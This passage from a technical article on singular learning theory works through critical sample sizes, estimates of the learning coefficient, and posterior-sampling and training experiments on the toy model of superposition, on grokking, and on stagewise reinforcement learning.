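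The constants can shift the boundary considerably, for example from 647 to 878 when Δc = 2. The prior is one source of a difference in c. The density of a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 at w* contributes half the squared length of w* to c. This term acts like weight decay whose total does not grow with n. Including it moves the predicted critical sample size for one of Chen and colleagues' transitions from about 327 to about 380.

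The switch can be gradual. In the example with Δc = 0, B's share of the probability held by the two regions rises from 9% at 358 examples to 91% at 912. If Δλ is 10 instead of 1, the crossing moves to about 9,100 examples, and the same rise takes only about 500 examples. Transitions between solutions that differ greatly in complexity are therefore sharper relative to the sample size at which they happen.

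With three or more candidates, some may never be preferred. Ignoring constants, the best solution minimises L + λ(log n)/n, so each unit of λ adds the same amount, (log n)/n. Suppose three solutions have λ of 1, 3 and 4 and losses of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. On the straight line between the first and the last, the loss at λ = 3 is 0.047. The middle solution lies above that line, so at every n one of the others has a lower total. Chen and colleagues derive the equivalent condition that, along a sequence of Bayesian transitions, the loss must fall by less and less for each added unit of λ.

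The solution with the most posterior probability does not always predict best. For a learner confined to one region, the expected loss on the next example is about L + λ/n, the rate at which the region's free energy grows. In the example, B predicts better from n = Δλ/ΔL = 100, but A has more posterior probability until n = 647, because the posterior depends on accumulated loss, which includes B's worse early predictions. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) makes the general point that minimising free energy and minimising generalisation loss are incompatible aims.

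### When the losses are equal

If two solutions have the same loss, nL cancels and the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy at large n. The λ log n terms alone give no crossing at any n above 1, so any crossing has to come from the constants or the log log n terms.

Suppose one solution's λ is lower by Δλ = 1 but its constant is higher by 5. The two free energies are equal at n = e⁵, or about 148. The odds in favour of this simpler solution grow only in proportion to n, so moving them from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour takes a hundredfold increase in data, from about 15 examples to about 1,500.

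Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) name the two cases in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. In a Type A transition, the loss falls and λ rises. In a Type B transition, the loss stays the same and λ falls, in exchange for a rise in the lower-order terms.

The equal-loss case is relevant to grokking because memorising and generalising solutions can fit the training data about equally well. Cullen and colleagues compare the two in networks that add modulo a prime, and find that generalisation corresponds to a lower λ. They note that the solution with lower λ gains posterior probability as n grows, and that competition between the solutions can produce a sharp switch at a critical sample size. But such a switch requires some difference in loss, for the reason just given.

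Cullen and colleagues distinguish sample size from training time. Grokking happens while the dataset stays fixed, so λ can be used to rank the two solutions but not to predict when gradient descent moves between them. The expansion also keeps w* fixed as n grows, whereas a memorising network needs different weights for each new set of examples. Varma and colleagues include this dependence on the dataset directly in their account.

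### What the formula assumes

The expansion describes the limit of infinite data, but a critical sample size comes from comparing solutions at one finite n. Chen and colleagues say that theory alone may not determine whether the expansion is accurate at that n. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) warns that, for a deep network, even a huge dataset is far from infinite.

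**Average losses.** Replacing the training loss Lₙ with its long-run average L ignores random variation between datasets. Suppose that, in the example above, the difference between A's and B's losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples. At n = 647, the total difference then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 across datasets, enough to move the crossing by roughly 300 examples. The expansion in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) shows that the constant-order term is also random.

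For squared error, ΔL depends on the assumed noise variance σ². Halving σ² doubles ΔL, which moves the crossing in the example from 647 to about 282.

The theory requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. The loss of a ReLU network can fail this condition at the ReLU's corner. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues find that the loss is not analytic at solutions that arrange four features in a square.

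**Relatively finite variance** requires all the best weights in a region to make the same predictions. It also requires that, as other weights approach them, the average squared difference in loss per example shrinks at least in proportion to the average difference. Both conditions hold if some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly, as when a teacher network of the same kind generates the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

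**The choice of regions.** The point w* must lie inside its region and have the lowest loss there, and the prior must be positive at w*. If other weights in the region have the same loss and a smaller λ, the region's free energy depends on their λ instead. A saddle point cannot serve as w*, because any region around it contains weights with lower loss. Moving a border between regions changes the constant terms in their free energies.

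### Estimating λ by sampling

When no exact formula is available, λ can be estimated from how much the loss rises as the weights wander around w*. The method samples from a posterior in which an inverse temperature β weakens the influence of the data, so that weights have probability proportional to e^(−nβLₙ(w))φ(w). The integral of this expression around w* shrinks as (nβ)^(−λ), apart from a factor for the loss at w*. Differentiating its logarithm shows that the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). The estimator is therefore

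λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)).

The usual choice is β = 1/log n. At that temperature, the average of nLₙ(w) is about nL + λ log n, so it also estimates the free energy. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that the two agree in these leading terms and shows how to estimate λ without knowing the true distribution. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that the average lacks the log log n term. With 1,000 examples and a multiplicity of 2, this makes the estimated free energy too high by about 1.9, which understates a region's probability by a factor of seven.

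Lau and colleagues keep the samples near w* by penalising the squared distance from it. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes small gradient steps on random batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step. The estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where exact values are known. Lau and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that the penalised version has the same coefficient as the original region.

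Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for ResNet18, an image classifier they trained on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. No exact values of λ exist for this network, so they rely only on comparisons between similar runs.

The sampler's step size is the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the samples do not spread out enough before the run ends, and λ̂ comes out too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors push λ̂ up. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the plain sampler could give plausible but inaccurate results with no obvious warning. A version that adapts its steps was more stable, and it failed visibly when its step size was too large.

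If training has not reached a minimum, the samples can drift to a lower loss than the baseline Lₙ(w*) and make λ̂ negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tracked five small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. With the current loss as the baseline, the average estimate was −3,161 after one pass through the data, 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. With the lowest loss along the sampling path as the baseline, the average fell from 117 to 91 between passes 40 and 100. The choice of baseline therefore determined whether the networks appeared to become simpler or more complex over that period.

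Noise from evaluating the loss on small batches can be just as damaging. Cai tested the loss w² with nβ = 10,000, where an error of 0.001 in the baseline changes λ̂ by 10. The true λ is 0.5, but using the lowest noisy loss as the baseline gave 11.0. An estimator based on the variance of the loss needs no baseline, but noise inflated its estimate to 6.8. Cai then measured the noise by evaluating the loss repeatedly at the same weights, and subtracting it brought this estimate down to 0.58.

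Even with perfect sampling, the estimate λ̂ can be far from its limit. For a²b², Cai's exact integral shows that λ̂ approaches 1/2 only logarithmically as nβ grows. With nβ = 10,000 and samples held within a distance of about 2, λ̂ is 0.43. To bring it within 0.01 of 1/2, nβ would have to be about 2 × 10⁴¹.

These errors matter more when locating a phase boundary than when describing one network, because the critical sample size depends on the difference between two values of λ. If the true values are 50 and 51, a 2% error in either estimate can hide the difference or double it.

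## Testing a predicted boundary by sampling the posterior

A critical sample size is a prediction about the posterior, so the direct test is to draw weights from the posterior at different sample sizes and count how many belong to each solution. Chen and colleagues did this for the toy model of superposition with six features and two hidden dimensions. They predicted that the most probable solution would change from a pentagon, which stores five features, to a hexagon, which stores all six, at about 600 examples. In the samples, the switch appeared between 600 and 700. This close match depends on the rough parts of the calculation, though other parts are exact.

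### The loss of a polygon

Each example has one active feature, chosen at random from the six, with a value x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights in W and six biases. Because only one feature is active at a time, the average squared error is an elementary integral, and Chen and colleagues obtain a closed formula for it for any weights.

For a regular pentagon or hexagon, the formula is short. Let every stored column have length l and every stored feature have bias −t, and let g be the dot product of two neighbouring columns. When a stored feature has value x, its own output is ReLU(l²x − t), and each of its two neighbours outputs ReLU(gx − t) when it should output zero. The remaining columns point more than 90 degrees away, so the ReLU silences them. Averaged over x, the two neighbours add

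2(g − t)³/(3g)

to the squared error. The negative bias suppresses this interference, but it also removes small values of the active feature itself. In the pentagon, the neighbours stay silent until x reaches 0.67, and the feature's own output is zero until x reaches 0.21. In the hexagon, the columns are closer together and need a stronger bias, so these values are 0.71 and 0.35.

With the best l and t for each polygon, the average error on a stored feature is 0.0158 in the pentagon and 0.0482 in the hexagon. The pentagon ignores one feature, and when that feature is active the average error is 1/3. The total losses are therefore

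- pentagon: 5/6 × 0.0158 + 1/6 × 1/3 = 0.0687
- hexagon: 0.0482

The hexagon stores each feature less accurately but has the lower loss because it ignores none.

### Why the polygons are critical points

To prove that these polygons are critical points, Chen and colleagues describe W by the lengths of its columns and the angles between neighbouring columns. In a regular polygon, the loss has the same slope with respect to every angle. The angles must add up to 360 degrees, so widening one narrows others, and the first-order effects cancel. The slopes with respect to length and bias must also be zero, which gives two polynomial equations in l and t. The relevant solution is l = 1.170 and t = 0.282 for five features, and l = 1.321 and t = 0.618 for six.

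The pentagon remains a critical point with a sixth feature. If that feature's column is short enough and its bias is negative, the network never responds to it, and the loss is the five-feature loss plus a constant from the sixth feature.

Polygons with seven and eight corners are also solutions when there are enough features. Chen and colleagues found no solution for polygons with between 9 and 203 corners, except when the number of corners is a multiple of four. They do not claim to have found every critical point. For six features, they list 18 families, most of them variants of a square.

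### Learning coefficients by counting

Near the pentagon and the hexagon, the loss rises quadratically in every direction that changes it, so λ is half the number of those directions.

In the hexagon, all 18 weights affect the loss, but rotating the whole figure does not change it. That leaves 17 constrained directions, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the two numbers in the ignored column and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 14/2 = 7.

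A third candidate to check sets the ignored feature's bias to 1/12 instead of a negative value, so the network always outputs the feature's average value. This lowers the pentagon's loss slightly, but it constrains three more directions by fixing the bias and forcing the column to have zero length.

| Solution | Loss | Constrained directions | λ | Half the squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
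| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 14 | 7 | at least 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 17 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 17 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The positive-bias pentagon would become more probable than the ordinary one only at about 1,600 examples. By then the hexagon, which has the same λ and a lower loss, is much more probable than either, so the boundary to test is the one between the ordinary pentagon and the hexagon.

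Predicting the crossing requires precise values of λ. Chen and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling and got 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.59. The difference between the estimates, Δλ, is 1.3, close to the true 1.5, but its uncertainty is about 1.0. If we use only the leading terms of the free energy and vary Δλ within that uncertainty, the predicted crossing ranges from about 60 to 760 examples.

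### Where the free energies cross

The hexagon lowers the loss by ΔL = 0.02055 and raises λ by Δλ = 1.5. Without constants, the free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n,

which gives n ≈ 445.

This calculation omits a factor of ½. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to e^(−½ × squared error), but they define the loss as the squared error without the ½. The free energy should be calculated with the loss that appears in the exponent, so ΔL should be half as large, which puts the crossing at n ≈ 1,010. Omitting the ½ is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of ½ instead of 1.

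Their appendix explains how they get about 600. They keep the printed losses and add the constant for a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, which is half the squared length of a solution's weights. The hexagon has one more stored column and longer columns, so its constant is higher by Δc = 2.75, and the equation becomes

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

Its solution is n = 601.

| Difference in loss | No constants | With the prior constant |
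|---|---|---|
| As printed, 0.02055 | 445 | 601 |
| With the ½, 0.01028 | 1,010 | 1,317 |

In the first calculation, each unit of Δc moves the crossing by about 58 examples. With the ½, the free energies separate more slowly, so each unit moves it by about 114. An error of two or three units in Δc can therefore determine whether this prediction succeeds, though it would be negligible at a million examples.

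### What the prior constant leaves out

Chen and colleagues say that the constant terms are not well understood and assume that the prior makes the largest contribution, but a power of 2π contributes just as much. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) shows that the Laplace approximation for a bowl-shaped minimum in d weights contains a factor of (2π)^(d/2). The same factor applies to the constrained directions of a polygon. The hexagon has three more of these directions, so the factor lowers its constant by 1.5 log 2π, or 2.76, which almost exactly cancels the prior's 2.75.

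The rest comes from the curvatures and from how far the pentagon's ignored column and bias can move without changing the loss. Chen and colleagues include neither contribution. They give the pentagon's prior constant as a lower bound because the pentagon's free bias can take any negative value, and a bias larger in magnitude adds more to the squared length.

Random variation between datasets also affects the boundary. The pentagon can leave out any of the six features, and the loss is lowest when it leaves out one that happens to be rare or weak in the data. With 650 examples, the squared values of one feature add up to about 36, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The smallest of the six totals is typically about 6 below the average, so leaving out that feature instead of an average one lowers the total loss by about 6, or 3 with the ½. This is partly offset because pentagons that leave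 out other features then contribute little probability, which reduces the pentagons' combined log probability by up to log 6, or 1.8. The net effect is to delay the switch to the hexagon, and a calculation with average losses does not include it.

The prediction of 601 is therefore less precise than it looks. A crossing at 650 would require a Δc of about 3.6 with the printed losses, or about −3.0 with the factor of ½. Neither value is implausible, so we cannot tell from the position of the switch which calculation is right.

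The steepness of the switch might distinguish the printed losses from the halved ones. Moving from odds of 10 to 1 for the pentagon to 10 to 1 for the hexagon takes about 250 more examples under the printed losses with the prior constant, and about 600 under the halved losses with a crossing at 650. Averaging over datasets would blur the difference, because each dataset has its own crossing.

### Sampling the posterior

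Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Such methods take a long random walk through the weights, designed to spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. NUTS uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves and ends each one when the path starts to double back.

They generated ten datasets at each sample size. For each dataset, they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each and continued for 5,000 more. Keeping every tenth step gave 3,000 samples of the weights per dataset.

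They then sorted the samples by the number of positive biases and the number of corners on the convex hull of the six columns, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around their tips. A sample with no positive biases counted as a pentagon if its hull had five corners and as a hexagon if it had six.

The most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. The positive-bias pentagon appeared alongside both but much less often, as predicted from the free energies.

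The experiment is good evidence that the pentagon's extra freedom matters, though it is weak evidence for the exact figure of 601. The hexagon has the lower loss at every sample size, so the loss alone predicts no boundary. The prior's preference for small weights is not enough to explain the result either. With the prior constant but no difference in λ, the crossing would be at 134 examples, or 268 with the factor of ½. The Bayesian information criterion would penalize both solutions for all 18 weights, so it would not help separate them. To delay the switch until 650 without a difference in λ, the constants would have to differ by about 13, or 6.7 with the factor of ½.

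Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fewer features. With four features, a square has zero loss, and it was the most common solution at every sample size, as predicted. With five, the most common solution changed from the square to the pentagon as the sample size grew. The five-feature test is less precise because the loss is not analytic at the square, so the square's λ ranges from 4 to 5.5 depending on the direction of approach. With the printed losses and prior constants, that range puts the predicted crossing between about 190 and 380 examples.

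### How the sorting could mislead

The number of corners does not show whether a sample is close to a regular polygon. Six columns in a lopsided arrangement count as a hexagon, and samples near an undiscovered critical point could be counted toward a known one. If that happened often, the counts would no longer measure the solutions whose free energies were used in the prediction.

The rule has a reasonable margin for the pentagon and the hexagon. If the other columns stay in place, a hexagon's column has to shrink to half its length before it stops being a corner. A pentagon's ignored column starts to affect the loss at a length of about 0.3, but it has to grow to about 0.95 before it becomes a corner. The biases of the stored features are also well below zero in both polygons.

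The square has no such margin because its four stored features have biases of exactly zero, so even a slight disturbance can make one positive. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the rule for the smaller models. With four features, they ignored the biases, and with five, they counted a positive bias only if its column was shorter than 0.5.

They also checked the sorting by eye. They plotted the samples with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane and tends to keep similar points together, using a distance that ignores rotations and relabelling of the features. They then inspected several samples from each cluster. At 1,000 examples, the largest cluster consisted of hexagons and a smaller one of pentagons, some with a short sixth column and a large negative bias. Those samples belong with the pentagons because the network still ignores the sixth feature.

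### Why small and large samples are unreliable

Chen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from their results below 400 examples. The posterior is more spread out there, so more samples lie far from any critical point or close to a border between regions, where the corner count means little. Variants of the square with large negative biases also start to account for a noticeable share of the probability. These variants store fewer features and have high losses but low λ, and the main comparison excludes them. The free-energy formula is also least accurate at small n, so even a good match between theory and experiment could be a coincidence. Above 400 examples, the samples they inspected were close to known critical points, and few were unclassifiable.

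The sampler fails at much larger sample sizes. The counts measure probability only if the chains move freely between solutions. To check this, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss and the type of solution along each chain, and looked for chains that never visited solutions the others had found. At 1,000 examples, every chain visited the hexagon and at least one less probable solution. At 4,000, most chains started near the positive-bias pentagon and rarely left, and only one of them found the hexagon, so the share of hexagons depended mainly on where the chains had started.

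Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, predict that a Bayesian student learns a teacher's features one at a time, each at its own critical amount of data. Their samples match the predicted errors and overlaps, but they start each chain with the features that the theory predicts are learnable set to the teacher's values. This tests the theory's description of each state but does not independently locate the boundary between states, because a chain could stay near its starting point even on the wrong side of the boundary.

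It is harder for a sampler to move freely through the posterior of a larger network. *From Global to Local* argues for sampling around one solution at a time because sampling a neural network's whole posterior is so difficult. But local samples do not directly show how probability is divided between distant solutions. For small networks, *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) offers an alternative sampler that estimates the probability of the data under the whole model and can scan for phase transitions.

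### A switch in the posterior is not a step in training

Each point on the measured curve comes from a separate posterior with its own number of examples, so the experiment does not track a network moving from the pentagon to the hexagon as it learns. A NUTS chain can cross between them at a fixed sample size, but it moves randomly and can reach weights with a higher loss. Gradient descent can remain at a pentagon long after the hexagon has become more probable, and Chen and colleagues never saw a transition from pentagon to hexagon in their training runs.

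The free-energy theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

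## Testing a predicted boundary against gradient descent

Gradient descent follows the local slope and never compares two solutions, so a training run can miss the one that a derived boundary favours.

Gradient descent can miss the best solution because of where it starts. If a barrier separates two minima, a run that starts on the wrong side stays there, as the hysteresis of the three-factor product showed. In the attention model, runs from random weights could end in either minimum or in neither. Even without a barrier, training can take very long to find the best solution.

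### Slow escapes from saddles

If we drop the penalty from the weight-decay example and set the target for the product of factors to 1, the point where every factor is zero becomes a saddle. When all the factors start at 0.01 and gradient descent moves in very small steps, a product of two factors reaches half its target after 4.6 units of training time, while a product of three takes 99. When the factors start at 0.001, the times are 6.9 and 999.

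The difference comes from the slope near zero, which is proportional to the size of the factors when there are two and to the square of their size when there are three. At the saddle, the loss curves downward in some direction with two factors but is flat to second order with three. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews work on both kinds of saddle and notes that training can settle at the flatter kind in practice.

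According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), every local minimum of a linear network's squared error is also a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. A long plateau in the network's loss is therefore a slow passage near a saddle.

### Sample size and training time

A critical sample size describes how the posterior changes as the dataset grows, whereas a training run usually keeps the dataset fixed and changes only the weights. Both can produce a sequence of solutions, and in a linear network with one hidden layer the two sequences can look similar.

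Levine describes a case in which the task splits into independent components. If the weights start small, balanced between the layers and aligned with the components, the learned strength a of a component whose true strength is s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Suppose two components have strengths 1 and ½, and both start at 0.0001. The first reaches half its strength at time 4.6 and the second at 8.5. With the dataset fixed, the loss stays near 0.625, drops to a plateau at 0.125, and then drops to zero.

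A Bayesian learner also picks up the stronger component first, but for a different reason. Learning a component lowers the loss by s²/2. If both components add the same amount to λ, the weaker one needs n/log n to be four times as large before the reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity. In training, the weaker component takes less than twice as long to learn as the stronger one. Finding the same order in both processes is therefore weak evidence that one explains the other.

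Practical training adds noise because it computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) models this noise and finds that it does not fundamentally change the movement from saddle to saddle. The noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned that component.

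### Training the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments on the model with six features and two hidden dimensions, each with a dataset of 1,000 examples. In the first, they started each run at a square, with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, so that it would pass early through critical points with high loss. Each run made 4,500 passes through the data in batches of 20, or 225,000 steps. An appendix reports runs from 30 random seeds. Seven made a transition, three of them from a square to a pentagon.

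In the second set, they sampled 400 starting points from the posterior given only 100 examples, where high-loss solutions are still common, and trained each for 5,000 passes. In both sets, the loss levelled off at values that match those of the known critical points.

Most of these critical points are variants of the square. Some corners can have a bias so negative that they never produce an output, which leaves fewer than four stored features. As in the pentagon, an ignored feature can have either a negative bias or a small positive one. The observed sequences were:

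| Stored features | Ignored features with a positive bias | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1.9 → 2.1 → 3.0 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2.6 → 3.4 → 5.3 |
| 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 | 4.1 → 5.8 → 7 → 8.5 |

The values of λ for the two pentagons at the end of the last row are exact, and the others are estimates from separate sampling runs at each critical point. The loss falls and λ rises at every step. Chen and colleagues also estimated λ during training, using a shorter sampling run with fixed settings, and saw it jump at each transition. They call the loss and λ curves "opposing staircases".

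The second column of the table suggests a simpler mechanism. Every step but the last adds one stored feature and removes one positive bias. A feature with a positive bias always produces an output, so training can adjust its column until the network stores it. A feature that outputs zero on every example has no gradient, so training doesn't change it. The first three sequences end when no positive biases remain, which suggests that the starting biases largely determine how many more features a run can store.

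The same mechanism could explain why Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon become a hexagon, even though the posterior already favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. In the standard pentagon, the sixth feature is silent, so no batch of examples can change its column or bias. The pentagon with a positive sixth bias is a local minimum, because the loss rises in every direction except rotation. Chen and colleagues say the transition may still occur, with a low probability at each step.

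The last step in the table, from the ordinary pentagon to the one with a positive bias, requires the sixth feature to produce some output. Training must therefore sometimes come close to the ordinary pentagon before that output falls to zero.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues point out that a Bayesian transition need not have a dynamical counterpart, because the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is the converse, that every dynamical transition from one solution to another has a Bayesian counterpart, so the missing step from pentagon to hexagon is not a counterexample.

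The hypothesis requires only that the two free energies cross at some sample size. That sample size can differ from the size of the training set, and other solutions can be more probable than these two at the crossing. If we ignore constant terms, a crossing exists whenever the loss falls and λ rises. Training usually lowers the loss, so the hypothesis then amounts to the claim that λ rises at each transition.

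λ rises at all eight steps in the table, but two of the rises are much smaller than the standard deviations, which are between 0.8 and 1.0. From one stored feature to two, the estimate goes from 1.90 to 2.10 in the first sequence and from 1.62 to 1.69 in the second. With the printed losses and prior constants, the crossings would come at about 23 and 14 examples, too few for the free-energy formula to be reliable. Chen and colleagues call these two cases inconclusive.

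For the remaining steps, the crossings exist and come in the right order. In the last sequence, they occur at roughly 190 examples, then between 240 and 380 depending on the λ used for the square, and then at about 1,600. This agreement is real, but the linear network above showed the same kind of agreement without any causal link between the two orders.

The final crossing also shows that training does not follow the free energy. With 1,000 training examples, the formula still gives the ordinary pentagon a lower free energy than the one with a positive bias, but training moved to the positive-bias pentagon because its loss is lower.

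### What λ means at a saddle

λ is defined only at a local minimum. Around a saddle, some weights have a lower loss than the saddle itself, so the volume of good-enough weights does not shrink to zero with the tolerance. If the plateaus of a training run are saddles, the rising staircase of λ has no clear meaning on them.

The pentagon and the hexagon are minima, so their values are reliable, but some of the squares may not be minima. At several high-loss plateaus, the training-time estimates of λ were negative because the sampler had moved to weights with lower loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too large a step size, and smaller steps did reduce the problem. For the estimates in the table, they also discarded any sampling run that spent more than 5% of its time below the loss of the critical point. This is sensible if the point is a shallow minimum, but it would also hide the behaviour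 we would expect at a saddle.

Levine includes this in his open problems for mathematicians as "Opposing staircases". He asks for the right quantity to measure at each saddle of a deep linear network, where both the training path and the Bayesian side are explicit. The next step would be to prove or refute that this quantity rises as the loss falls. He suggests one candidate, a two-sided exponent based on the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

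We can try this candidate on the two-factor product with a target of 1. Its loss is

½(ab − 1)² = ½ − ab + ½a²b².

Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss is within ε of ½ when |ab| is below about ε. If a and b range between −1 and 1, this region has area 4ε(1 + log(1/ε)), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is ½. The candidate therefore falls from 1 to ½ as training descends from the saddle to a solution, whereas the staircase picture requires it to rise.

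This problem arises at any saddle, because nearby weights with the same loss as the saddle form a surface that separates higher losses from lower ones. A layer around this surface with a thickness proportional to ε has a volume proportional to ε, so the two-sided exponent can never exceed 1, no matter how much the network has learned. It therefore cannot reproduce a rise like the one from 4.1 to 8.5 in the last row of the table. Levine also proposes running the existing estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check, but even if the estimate rose, we would still need to define what it measures.

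### Which solution is preferred, and when training moves

In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero when the network starts to generalise, so any change in complexity happens at nearly constant loss. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for λ and use it to rank the memorising and generalising solutions. They use only experiments to study when training moves from one to the other.

The networks add two numbers modulo a prime p and have K hidden neurons that square their inputs. The estimate for memorisation assumes that the hidden weights barely move and only the output weights fit the data. When K is above 2p − 1 but well below p², this gives a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The estimate for generalisation assumes a typical solution that uses all the neurons, which gives a λ of K(3p − 1)/2.

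Their main experiment had p = 53 and K = 1,024. With these values, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorisation and about 80,900 for generalisation. This is the reverse of the ranking they argue for, and it would hold for any p and K, since 3p − 1 is always larger than p. The two values are not really comparable, because the memorisation value treats the hidden weights as frozen and counts only the output weights, while the generalisation value counts both.

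The value for generalisation is also too high for this task. There are 53² possible questions with 53 outputs each, so counting constrained directions can give a λ of at most 53³/2, or about 74,400. Cullen and colleagues warn that their formula is a generic reference value and that a trained network may have a lower λ, for example because it effectively uses fewer neurons. But the network would have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 neurons to fall below even the upper limit for memorisation.

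The evidence that λ falls during grokking therefore comes from estimates. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data alone and averaged over 100 random seeds. The estimate rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on held-out questions climbed sharply and training accuracy stayed the same. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a simpler measure of curvature, followed a similar path until the networks had generalised, but then the sum rose while the estimate of λ kept falling.

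The agreement across seeds makes chance an unlikely explanation, though a systematic error could affect every seed. Cai's digit networks showed that the choice of baseline can turn an apparent fall in complexity into a rise. Even if the curve is right, it tracks the transition as it happens rather than predicting when it will occur. The curve also limits how far we can generalize from the superposition experiments, because here λ falls during a dynamical transition.

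### Predicting waiting times

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the timing of transitions, proposing that the waiting time before a transition depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the solutions before and after it. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy it requires.

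For the first test, he trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 on 40% of the possible questions, and 168 of them grokked. For each of those, he estimated λ before and after the transition, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line had a negative slope but explained little of the variation.

Lakkapragada counts the negative slope as support, but the formula as printed makes the waiting time increase with the plotted difference, so the line should slope upwards. Leaving out the 332 networks that never grokked may also bias the result, since some of them might have grokked after a longer wait.

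The second test used 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 steps. A transition was any stretch of the smoothed loss curve that accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss. This time the slope was positive, but a cruder detection method made it negative. The waiting times also fell into three clusters, perhaps because of how transitions were detected. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

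Both tests measure the wrong difference for an Arrhenius law. The time to cross a barrier depends on its height above the starting point and hardly at all on the depth of the valley on the other side. At the phase boundary of the three-factor product, for example, the two solutions have the same objective value, yet a barrier still separates them. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free-energy barriers as future work, and a fair test of the hypothesis requires such a method.

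### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from correct answers. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and its regret is the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to this setting, with regret in place of loss. Under certain conditions, such as a deterministic environment and a network able to represent an optimal policy, a region's free energy is again n times the regret plus λ log n, up to smaller terms, where n is the number of episodes.

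In this setting the agent plays new episodes at every step, so the amount of data grows with training time, which removes one mismatch between theory and training. Elliott and colleagues predict that the agent will shift from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and that λ will rise at each shift.

They tested this in a game where a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The reward for reaching the cheese shrinks by a factor γ with each extra move. With probability α, the cheese is in a random cell, and otherwise it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Training typically passed through three phases:

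1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The averages for the three phases were 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The estimates rose sharply at each transition while the regret fell, as predicted. They chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with both transitions, so this stepwise pattern comes from favourable conditions. In every run, λ declined gradually during the third phase although the policy hardly changed.

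Some runs skipped the second phase. With γ = 0.99, the mouse never entered it when α was 0.6 or 0.7, and with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, it did so only sometimes. The free-energy formula allows this, because there may be no sample size at which an intermediate solution is best. With the average values of λ, the second phase is best at some sample size only if the first drop in regret is at least 0.48 times the second.

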